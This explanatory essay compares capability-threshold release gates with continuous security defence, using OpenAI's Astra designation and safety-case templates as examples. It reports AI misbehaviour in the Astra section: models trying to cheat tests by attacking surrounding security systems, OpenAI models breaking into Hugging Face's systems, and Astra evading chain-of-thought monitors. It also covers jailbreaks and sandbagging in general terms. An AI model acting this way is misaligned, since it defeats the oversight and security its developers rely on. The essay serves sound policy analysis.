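# Capability thresholds and continuous defence in deciding when to release AI models

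## Two ways to keep a dangerous system safe

Companies that build large AI models have to decide when a new model is safe enough to release. Most of the leading developers publish policies based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability described in advance. If a model reaches one, the developer promises to hold it back until stronger protections are in place. Engineers who secure ordinary software mostly work differently. They assume that any large program contains undiscovered flaws, so after release they keep finding and fixing flaws and watching for attacks. This practice can be called continuous defence.

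A bridge and a web browser show the difference. Before the Huajiang Grand Canyon Bridge in southern China opened on 28 September 2025 (Smithsonian magazine, *The Highest Bridge in the World Just Opened in China*, 2025), a testing team drove 96 trucks onto designated points on it. The five-day test was the final step before the bridge counted as safe for traffic, according to the BBC's *World's highest bridge completes key load-bearing test*.

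Google's Chrome browser never has such a day. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) announced version 157, released on 3 November 2026, together with its 213 security fixes. Google rated seven of the flaws Critical, its highest severity rating. Two outside researchers had reported another of the flaws to the company in March 2023, more than three and a half years before the fix. In early 2026 Google's AI tools found a flaw that had been in the code for over 13 years and could have helped an attacker read files on a user's computer. Google describes that discovery in *Stronger with every update* (2026), which treats a rising number of fixed bugs as no sign of failure.

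The load test was a gate, a decision point that a project may not pass until it meets stated conditions. Engineers keep inspecting a bridge for decades, but they decide only once whether to open it to traffic. Continuous defence has no such final decision. Version 157 of Chrome replaced version 156 but did not make the browser safe, and a new version now follows every two weeks, as Mason and Ravichandran (2026) explained in *Fresher features, faster fixes* when the faster schedule began.

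Unlike the traffic on a bridge, attackers look for the weakest point. Ross Anderson's *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, gives an example from locksmithing. A laboratory certifying high-security locks in 2000 might have required them to resist picking for ten minutes but set no requirement for bumping, another way of opening a lock without its key. By 2010, better tools had made bumping a major threat. The lock and its certificate had not changed, but the certificate was now weaker evidence that the lock was secure.

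### The working vocabulary

*Windows of Vulnerability* (2000) defines a vulnerability as a flaw in a product that could let somebody violate its security policy, the rules on who may do what. An exploit is a working method of abusing that flaw, for instance to read private data or take control of a machine. A patch is a software change that removes the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers, so no patch exists. Security writers also call an exploit a zero-day if attackers use it before a patch comes out.

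Since flaws will remain, engineers layer several imperfect protections so that one failure does not cause serious harm, an approach called defence in depth. Firefox, for example, runs each website in its own sandbox, a walled-off process with few privileges. An attacker who finds a bug in the code that displays web pages still needs a bug in the sandbox to get any further. *The zero-days are numbered*, published by Firefox's maker, Mozilla, concedes that attackers do find such pairs of bugs. Mozilla long aimed only to make such attacks prohibitively expensive.

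In AI, a capability is something a model can do, or can help a person do. One capability threshold set by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is the ability to significantly help people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reproduces this threshold. A threshold becomes a gate once a release depends on it. OpenAI's policy bars the company from deploying a model that reaches the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the level above, Critical, the company must have safeguards even during development.

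A safeguard is any measure that limits harm from a model. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, restrict who may use them, and monitor what users do. They also run classifiers, smaller automated systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as harmful. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, roughly as an exploit takes advantage of a flaw in a program. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful uses at once.

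### Capability, safeguard strength and harm

Someone who calls a model too dangerous to release may mean that the model can do something dangerous, that its safeguards are too weak to stop people from getting it to do so, or that releasing it will cause serious damage. People often confuse these claims, and evidence for one is poor evidence for another.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how far they can come apart. Suppose that criminals make 20,000 attempts in a year to break into companies with the help of a certain model. Safeguards stop 99 per cent of the attempts. When a request does get through, the model succeeds half the time against a target that has not installed the latest patches, and never against one that has. One target in ten is behind on its patches. Then

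break-ins = 20,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 10.

If somebody publishes a universal jailbreak and every attempt gets through, the figure rises to 1,000. If the safeguards stay the same but companies fall behind until half of them lack the patches, it rises to 50. The model's capability, the 0.5 in the middle, is the same in all three cases. This calculation is crude, because real attackers try again after a refusal and one break-in at a hospital can matter more than a hundred elsewhere. It also leaves out what the criminals could have done with other tools, which has to be subtracted from the total to find the risk this particular model adds.

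Developers could in principle draw their lines at any of these points. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of AI developers, compares the options. A risk threshold limits the likelihood or severity of harm, so it measures what people care about, but nobody can estimate future risk reliably. An outcome threshold starts from a specific disaster and tests how far a model would contribute to it, but realistic and complete scenarios are hard to write. A capability threshold is a less direct measure of risk but easier to test, and developers use it most for hacking. The choice is reasonable, but as the invented numbers show, a capability test fixes only one term in the sum and leaves the others open.

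### Where the two methods came from

In the 1970s and 1980s, some security engineers spoke dismissively of "penetrate-and-patch", which meant breaking into a system, fixing the hole and waiting for the next one. They hoped to avoid it through designs that exposed little to attack and through formal methods, which use mathematics to show that a program meets its specification. Anderson's *Secure Systems Development*, another chapter of the textbook, reports that this worked only in a few edge cases, such as cryptographic equipment. By the early 2000s the field had settled for managing the cycle of patches better, through agreed ways of reporting flaws to vendors and through teams that coordinate the response.

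Certification before sale lost credibility over the same period. Anderson wrote in 2020 that most people would find it quaint to trust a device because it had passed a $100,000 laboratory test five years earlier. Buyers increasingly need to know how long and how diligently the maker will keep patching it. The *Preface to the Third Edition* of Anderson's book says more generally that bugs are everywhere and exploits are inevitable, so engineers had better be good at detecting attacks, fixing flaws and recovering.

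*Patching is Not Security* (2014), a post from CERIAS, a research centre at Purdue University, objects that the ability to patch is not a security feature, because whatever made the patch necessary was already a failure. It recommends building systems that do not need patching, or that have some other protection when they fail. Its criticism of the field's priorities is hard to rebut, but its recommendation is unlikely to be enough on its own, because engineers tried for decades to build such systems and mostly could not, as Anderson recounts.

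Large software makers now combine the two approaches. Google patches Chrome every two weeks and is also moving parts of it to Rust, a programming language that rules out some common kinds of memory error. It also scans new code for vulnerabilities at about the time programmers submit it. In April 2026 Mozilla released a version of Firefox with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had identified. Its engineers concluded that the defects are finite and that defenders can at last find them all. That may be true of a given body of code on a given day, but programmers keep changing the code, and Google's security team warns that a minor edit in one place can turn harmless code elsewhere into a critical vulnerability. Mozilla adds that software written with AI could become too complex for humans to understand.

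AI developers turned to thresholds because the dangers that worried them might arrive quickly but did not exist yet, so there was nothing to patch. METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first that September. It rested on if-then commitments, under which the company would bring in stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of capability. Announcing the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) wrote that one internal aim had been to compel the company to put safeguards in place by making them a condition of launch. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By METR's count, twelve had done so by December 2025, and nine of the twelve policies used capability thresholds. Governments have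 since built on the idea. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk.

By Anthropic's own account, the record so far is mixed. The policy pushed the company to build better classifiers, which it deployed in May 2025 as part of its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. But levels fixed beforehand proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Models came close to a threshold and nobody could establish whether they had crossed it. In biology, Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests are too weak to show that it is high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are out before they finish. Since February 2026 the policy has called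 for a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers capabilities, threats and safeguards together. These reports bring Anthropic, which helped to start the threshold tradition, a step closer to the habits of security engineers.

### Why hacking is the hardest test

Both methods are meant to cover hacking. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum lists advanced cyber threats as a key risk in its framework, and continuous defence developed in software security. Hacking poses two problems for the threshold method.

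The first problem is that attackers and defenders need the same skill. Nearly every company in the Forum's survey treats the discovery of zero-days, or previously unknown vulnerabilities, as a major marker of danger, but Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find them. An Anthropic researcher working with Claude reported one of the seven Critical flaws in Chrome 157, and OpenAI's Codex Security reported several of the less severe ones. Restricting a model to keep this ability from criminals may also keep it from the people who maintain browsers, unless the model's developer can tell the two groups apart.

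The targets also change daily. Maintainers patch old vulnerabilities while programmers write new ones, and the Forum's report says that an advanced capability today may be commonplace defensive practice later. A model that can break into a browser in October may fail in November because of a browser update, even though the model hasn't changed. One of Meta's thresholds, for example, describes AI that finds critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software and reliably exploits them before defenders can find and patch them. Whether a model fits that description depends partly on how fast the defenders are, which no test of the model alone can measure. Biological thresholds have their own ambiguities, but the human immune system changes much more slowly than software.

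Capability thresholds can still be useful for managing hacking risks. The Forum's members have largely converged on two: a model that significantly helps people with little expertise to mount sophisticated attacks, and a system that carries out a whole attack without human involvement. They worry that the second kind could strike many targets at once, day and night, and overwhelm human defenders. Continuous defence depends on having time to respond. Google's security team typically needs a day or two to assess a flaw and write, test and release a fix, and then has to wait for users to restart their browsers. If attacks come faster than that, a developer may have to settle some matters before releasing a model.

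A developer makes many decisions about a single model: whether to keep training it, who gets access, whether to publish its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which nobody can recall once they are public), when to tighten a classifier, and when to withdraw the model. Which of these decisions need a threshold fixed in advance, and which need a process that continues as long as the model is in use?

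## How a capability threshold controls a release

AI companies have developed the threshold method most fully for deciding when to release a new model. The method rests on a kind of promise that Holden Karnofsky defended in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A developer names a capability and the protections it requires. If the capability appears first, the developer delays deployment, and if necessary further development, until the protections are ready. Karnofsky's main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Few people can give such help today, but a model with that ability, released to the public without safeguards, would make it available to everyone.

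People can agree to such a promise even if they disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive. Those who think such models are decades away give up little, because most of the obligations apply only if the capability arrives. The promise also gives developers a reason to start building tests and safeguards now, which benefits those who expect the capability next year. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to be enough, since they do not bind companies that don't make them. He saw them partly as a way to try out the details before governments wrote their own rules.

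The promise is of little use if the developer cannot tell when its condition has been met, and much of the work in a capability gate goes into checking this.

### From threat model to decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a policy first published in December 2023, describes such a gate step by step. It begins with a threat model, an account of how an AI model could lead to severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework sets thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. To qualify, an area has to pose a danger that OpenAI can measure and that people could not have created with the tools of 2021. The harm also has to be immediate or impossible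 to remedy. A gate is sensible in such cases because repair after the event does little good.

A threshold restates the threat model as an ability that an AI model could have. OpenAI sets two thresholds for each area of risk, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases a danger that already exists. In hacking, it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger.

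Evaluators then test the model, starting with automated tests. Each test has a score, set in advance, that suggests the model may have reached the threshold. Experts can follow up by trying to misuse the model, running laboratory studies or bringing in outside assessors. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, since a serious attacker would look for ways around refusals, and they give it the best tools available. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because someone may later find a better way to draw them out.

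That uncertainty calls for a safety margin. A developer can set the warning score below the level it considers dangerous, and can treat doubtful results as signs that the model has the capability. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's technical report on a model it released in September 2026, gives an example from biology. On a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63 per cent of 60 questions correctly, well below the warning score of 80 per cent. But it had declined to answer many of the questions fully, and when OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score rose to 90 per cent. Astra ended up above the warning score on three of four such tests. OpenAI treats it as High in biology as a precaution, though it says laboratory studies could change that conclusion.

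The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. It can also ask for more tests. The group weighs all the evidence, including how good the tests were, so the decision never follows automatically from a score.

If the model has crossed the threshold, a second report lists each route to severe harm, the safeguards that block it, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. The report must deal separately with malicious users and with a misaligned model, one that causes harm by acting against its developers' intentions. For a Critical model, the safeguards have to cover development as well as release. The group then recommends release, more testing of the safeguards, or a delay until the safeguards or the conditions of release improve. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee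 provides oversight.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold stops the release of models that can do certain things, but its purpose is to limit harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines whether developers should set limits on harm directly. Such a risk threshold might require that a model not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Other industries already set limits like this. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

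A developer could use a risk threshold to set a capability threshold. It would first choose an acceptable level of risk, then trace the steps by which a capability could lead to harm, and then find the level of capability at which the estimated risk exceeds that level.

Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator will accept one catastrophic hacking attack per century using a particular model, and that attackers make 50 attempts a year. Without safeguards, the capability threshold is a success rate of one in 5,000 attempts. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would cause an attack every 20 years, so its developer needs safeguards that stop at least 80 per cent of attempts. If attackers actually make 500 attempts a year, the threshold drops to one in 50,000, and the same model needs safeguards that stop at least 98 per cent.

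Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for using risk thresholds. A risk threshold concerns the harm itself, while a capability threshold may single out an ability that turns out to be harmless. Expressing the dangers of hacking and of biological weapons in the same units, such as expected deaths, helps a company spend its safety budget consistently. Fixing a limit in advance makes it harder for managers to see a risk estimate first and then decide that it is acceptable. Developers in 2024 mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm without considering how likely that was, which can make their capability thresholds too strict.

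The main drawback, as the Frontier Model Forum also found, is that such risks are hard to estimate. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail. Companies know what their models can do but know less than governments about the attackers. In the invented example, an error in the number of attempts changed the threshold by a factor of ten. A company that needs a low estimate also has an incentive to produce one. Even with perfect estimates, people would have to agree on a limit, and so far they have not. Official limits on the annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in a hundred billion, depending on the industry and the country.

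The three researchers therefore recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. Risk thresholds should help to set the capability thresholds, and companies should base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because capability tests are much less uncertain than risk estimates. A risk estimate can still be one consideration among several, for instance if a capability threshold is out of date. The researchers add that regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable. This division seems fair, provided that somebody revisits the capability threshold when the number of attackers or the state of the defences changes.

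Companies also have to decide which risks to attribute to a model. For hacking, which criminals managed before AI, Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what other models and tools already create. But if every company assumes that its rivals will soon release something equally dangerous, each can excuse its own release by describing the added risk as small. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, provided it first judges that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's.

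### What an imperfect test lets through

Tests of capability make mistakes too. Imagine, with invented numbers again, that 30 of every 100 models are over the line. A test catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the rest. It therefore flags 27 of the dangerous models and misses three. Of the 70 others it flags 14 and passes 56. The share of passing models that are over the line is

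3 ÷ (3 + 56) = about 5 per cent.

Passing the test reduces the chance that a model is above the capability threshold from 30 per cent to 5 per cent, which is useful but falls some way short of proving the model safe. Of the 41 flagged models, 14, or about a third, are delayed unnecessarily.

The 5 per cent depends on how many of the tested models are over the line, as well as on the test's accuracy. If models improve until 60 in every 100 are over the line and the test stays as accurate as before, it will wrongly pass six of those 60 and correctly pass 32 of the other 40. About 16 per cent of the models that pass will then be over the line. A developer that keeps using last year's test on this year's models may not notice that a pass has become much less reliable.

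A safety margin reduces misses but delays more safe models. If the developer lowers the warning score so that the test catches 97 per cent of dangerous models but wrongly flags 40 per cent of the rest, only about 2 per cent of passing models are dangerous in the original population. The number of models delayed needlessly doubles, from 14 to 28. How large the margin should be depends on how much harm a miss would do compared with a needless delay. For hacking, a needless delay leaves open vulnerabilities that defenders could have fixed in the meantime.

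### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI had to apply its release rules to a model that might have reached Critical, the highest capability level. A model reaches Critical for hacking if, without human help, it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems in real use (systems configured to resist attack) and build working exploits. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new end-to-end strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

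On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the same day that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

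OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. In this stage of training, a model tries tasks and gets rewards for success. It is unclear how much the threshold had to do with the pause. In July, OpenAI models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, presented the slowdown as a response to both that incident and the early evidence on Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) linked the two-week pause only to the incident.

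OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. That run was for future versions of Astra. On 1 September the company designated Astra as Critical, its first model to get that rating, and on 3 September it released the model to the public.

### The evidence for the designation

Astra's most striking result was a score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested. The benchmark gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the JavaScript code on web pages. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a description, the patch and standard development tools, and has five attempts to build an exploit. The score was among the least informative, though, because the flaws were old enough for Astra to have come across them in training.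 In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and got in through a different published one that it recalled from memory.

OpenAI therefore assembled a second set of 20 serious V8 flaws made public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. The company reports that Astra ran its own code on the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, with much less computation. During the test, Astra also discovered two zero-days and used them in its exploits. The zero-days are better evidence than the perfect score, because Astra could not have memorised flaws that nobody had published.

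Both sets start from a flaw that somebody else has found, whereas the first Critical condition requires a model to find its own. To test this, OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of widely used software, ordinary research tools and a goal, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The experts could intervene for safety and check the results but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a chain of exploits that broke out of a browser's sandbox. The experts then realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release. It succeeded after another 12 hours. On a hardened operating system, Astra turned an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine in less than 12 hours.

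An outside security company, Irregular, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-days affecting browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Perhaps Irregular meant something stricter by "hardened" than OpenAI did. The threshold also covers "many" hardened critical systems, while the detailed results from OpenAI's own experts concern one browser and one operating system. The designation is a reasonable and cautious reading of this evidence, since OpenAI could have cited these gaps to call the model High instead.

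There is less published evidence on the second condition, which concerns whole attacks. Irregular also set Astra ten long offensive tasks in sandboxed environments without public internet access. According to OpenAI, Astra solved nine of them at least once, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved six. Astra's average success rate was 59 per cent, 32 percentage points higher than its predecessor's. That is a large improvement, but it does not establish that Astra can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. The designation did not depend on showing this, since either condition is enough, and OpenAI attributed the rating to Astra's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws.

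### The safeguards and the limits on access

To release a Critical model, OpenAI had to show that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of malicious users exploiting Astra's abilities and the risk of Astra doing damage on its own initiative. The figure OpenAI publicised most on misuse came from a test in which other AI models wrote prompts intended to get past Astra's refusals. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the hacking requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

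The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's improvement, because the attackers designed their prompts to defeat earlier models. However, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that played no part in Astra's training, which makes the improvement more credible. The test left out the classifiers and other safeguards that surround the model in use, so the 8.5 per cent of prompts that got through is not the released product's failure rate. A patient attacker can also try many times and adjust each attempt, so a refusal rate on a fixed list of prompts measures only part of how hard a model is to misuse.

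Before the release, OpenAI also attacked the whole system, including its safeguards. Its automated searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added defences against them. Four outside firms found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI still considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model of this type. It aims to make them difficult to find and keeps a team ready to respond when someone finds one. It therefore released the model expecting to keep repairing the safeguards.

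To study the second risk, OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking tasks and left them a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra did not try in any. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to its system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

OpenAI's monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and can stop a task that looks unauthorised. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor this way than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning, and when researchers told it to evade the monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, concluded that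 Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether it actually could. OpenAI took the trend seriously but still released the model, arguing that Astra broke safety rules less often than its predecessor and that monitoring was only a second layer of protection.

OpenAI also limited most users' access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities. It gave them first to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. The first group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*. Under its standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of tasks that required a working demonstration of an exploit, compared with 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue access. The version most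 people received in September was therefore much weaker at hacking than the one OpenAI had rated Critical.

The limits hindered defenders outside the programme, who need to demonstrate exploits to find out which flaws are urgent. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI admitted the limits would also block some legitimate security work.

### Rule and judgement in the Astra decision

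Four weeks passed between the first warning and the release. Some of that delay would probably have happened under any policy, even one without a capability threshold. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and that the company then took extra time to make sure the launch was safe.

Other changes are easier to trace to the threshold. After 7 August OpenAI began to monitor every internal use of Astra with tools, where it had previously required this only for certain training and tests. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered. A significant number of Astra projects were still on hold on 18 August because they had not met the new security standard. The rating also led to the narrower access, at some commercial cost, since OpenAI sees sales of defensive security tools as an important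 source of revenue. Some of these changes took effect before OpenAI was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold.

The written rule for Critical models was stricter. OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after it could no longer rule out that capability, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. Meanwhile, some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls.

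OpenAI can defend this by pointing to the wording, which applies the halt to models that reach the threshold. The company did not find that Astra had reached it until 1 September. However, it announced that finding in the same post in which it said it believed the safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI decided both when "cannot rule out" became "meets" and when the safeguards were ready. A company that controls both decisions can time them so that a mandatory halt never begins. Nothing in its posts suggests that OpenAI delayed the finding for this purpose, but the framework would not have prevented it from doing so.

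The standard for release also leaves room for judgement. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the framework doesn't quantify this. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical blog post about the 2025 version, objected that the framework's sections on safeguards mostly set no level of assurance, so the policy "isn't much of a commitment". The Astra release partly supports this objection. OpenAI tested the safeguards at length and published many of the results, including unfavourable ones. But it had not set any figure in advance that would have obliged it to wait, such as a maximum rate of successful jailbreaks or a minimum ability to catch a model that is trying to hide.

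Government testers and private firms examined Astra, but they had no vote in the decision under the framework. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group based its recommendation on an internal safeguards report, and the company's leaders based their decision on the same report. OpenAI published only a summary of the report because it considers some of the details too useful to attackers.

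## Safety cases and how they are kept up to date

Engineers in older industries write safety cases, which resemble OpenAI's internal report on Astra's safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for AI. Railways, aviation and offshore engineering use it too. Engineers are meant to start the safety case early in a system's development and maintain it until the system goes out of service. A safety case can therefore support a decision to release a model, and the people monitoring the model afterwards can use it to see which facts have to stay true.

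### The parts of a safety case

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, use a common notation for safety cases made up of claims, arguments and evidence. The top claim is usually too broad to prove directly, so the developer breaks it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one. An argument is the reasoning that connects one level to the next. It may split a claim into parts, or replace a claim about the world with a testable claim about something similar. Either step depends on assumptions, such as that the list of parts is complete or that the test resembles real life. A defeater is a reason a claim might be false despite the evidence.

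Suppose that a company wants to sell access to a model that can find software flaws and write exploits. One branch of its safety case might look like this, with all the details invented:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Selling access to the model will not significantly help unskilled people break into hospitals. |
| Argument | To get such help, they would have to get past the safeguards or steal the model, and they can do neither. |
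| Narrower claim | Unskilled people cannot get a working exploit past the safeguards in 100 hours. |
| Argument | Hired testers could not do it, and unskilled attackers would do no better. |
| Evidence | Records of 30 testers who each tried for 100 hours |
| Assumption | The testers were at least as able and as motivated as the attackers. |
| Defeater | A skilled person may publish a jailbreak that anybody can copy. |

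The testers did fail, but the defeater undermines the inference that attackers would fail too, because an unskilled attacker can copy a jailbreak without being able to find one. The company would have to answer it, for instance by showing that it notices published jailbreaks and blocks them within a day, which is a new claim that needs its own evidence. If the company had published only the testers' results, readers might not have noticed that the safety of the release also depended on how fast the company responds.

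### Arguing that a model is unable to do harm

The simplest safety case for a model is that it could not do serious harm even without safeguards. In 2024, developers relied largely on this inability argument, often without spelling it out. That year, Goemans and colleagues wrote a template that applies it to hacking.

The template divides attacks into conventional and novel ones. For conventional attacks, the developer lists scenarios that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. In one, a person with some technical background but no expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer must show that the model does not make this person as capable as the next tier of attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice". The developer should test at least the easiest scenarios, since a model that doesn't help with those is unlikely to help with harder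 ones.

Nobody can run the experiment on a real power grid, so the developer uses "capture the flag" exercises instead, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. A score is hard to interpret without baselines showing how well non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search. The developer must also show that its evaluators brought out the model's full ability with better prompts, added tools and extra training, and that the model did not underperform on purpose.

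Goemans and colleagues list defeaters, or reasons the argument might fail, throughout their safety case. Commercial pressure may lead evaluators to pick tasks that the model does badly on. Governments keep some methods of attack secret, so the list of scenarios may be incomplete. A state with a private collection of vulnerabilities could use it to train the model to hack better than the evaluators could train it to.

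Novel attacks are harder to deal with because developers can't test for attacks that no one has thought of. For these attacks, the template relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. It therefore includes some continuous defence even for a model that has passed every test. The researchers note that harm could occur faster than the monitors can react, and that a company has strong incentives not to withdraw its product.

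As models improve, the main argument, inability, eventually fails. Suppose that non-experts working alone solve 10 of 50 exercises and apprentices solve 25. With the help of three successive models, the non-experts solve 14, then 21, then 32. The first result comfortably supports the inability argument, the second barely supports it, and the third refutes it, so the developer needs a different argument. The inability argument can also fail without a new model, if somebody builds better tools around the old one. A developer can allow for this with a safety margin, but it will then need a different argument sooner.

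OpenAI could not have made an inability argument for Astra, that is, argued that the model was safe because it lacked dangerous capabilities, since Astra had found and used zero-days in a browser. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that once a model has such capabilities, developers have to argue from the measures that keep people from misusing them. A capability threshold marks roughly the point at which developers have to switch to this second kind of argument.

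### Arguing that the safeguards hold

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through such an argument for an imaginary AI assistant. Without safeguards, the assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm, where a novice is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer wants to show that, with safeguards, the assistant adds no more than a fixed amount of expected harm per year. The safeguards include trained refusals, classifiers, identity checks and account bans. The developer also pays for reports of jailbreaks and retrains its models every 24 hours to resist newly discovered ones.

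First, the developer measures how much effort it takes to defeat these safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. A red team, a group of people paid to get past the safeguards, then tries to obtain answers, which the developer grades from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model). This produces a curve for each tester relating hours spent to requests fulfilled. The developer tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty instead of banning them, because banned testers would spend much of their time opening new accounts. A separate team works out the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks.

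Next, the developer converts effort into harm. In simplified form,

expected harm per year = attempts per year × average chance of success × harm per success.

An attacker's chance of success depends on how long they keep trying, so the developer averages it over an estimate of how much time different attackers will invest. Safeguards lower this chance by making attacks take longer. If a plan needs 30 days of help from the unprotected model, and getting past the safeguards takes another 90 days, an attacker who gives up after two months will fail. To find the marginal risk, the developer makes the same calculation for a world without the assistant and subtracts the result.

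The numbers in this example are invented. Out of 100 attempts a year, 80 end after 30 days and 20 last for 120 days. With the unprotected model, the chance of success is zero after a week of help, 0.5 per cent after 15 days, 2 per cent after 30, 5 per cent after 60 and 10 per cent after 120. Without any model, 1 per cent of the 120-day attempts succeed and none of the 30-day attempts do.

| Situation | Success rate, 30-day attempts | Success rate, 120-day attempts | Successes per year | Added by the model |
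|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0% | 1% | 0.2 | – |
| Each day of help costs three days of jailbreaking | 0% | 2% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Each day of help costs one day of jailbreaking | 0.5% | 5% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Safeguards no longer work | 2% | 10% | 3.6 | 3.4 |

If the developer will accept at most one additional success per year, it can release the model in the second row but not the one in the third.

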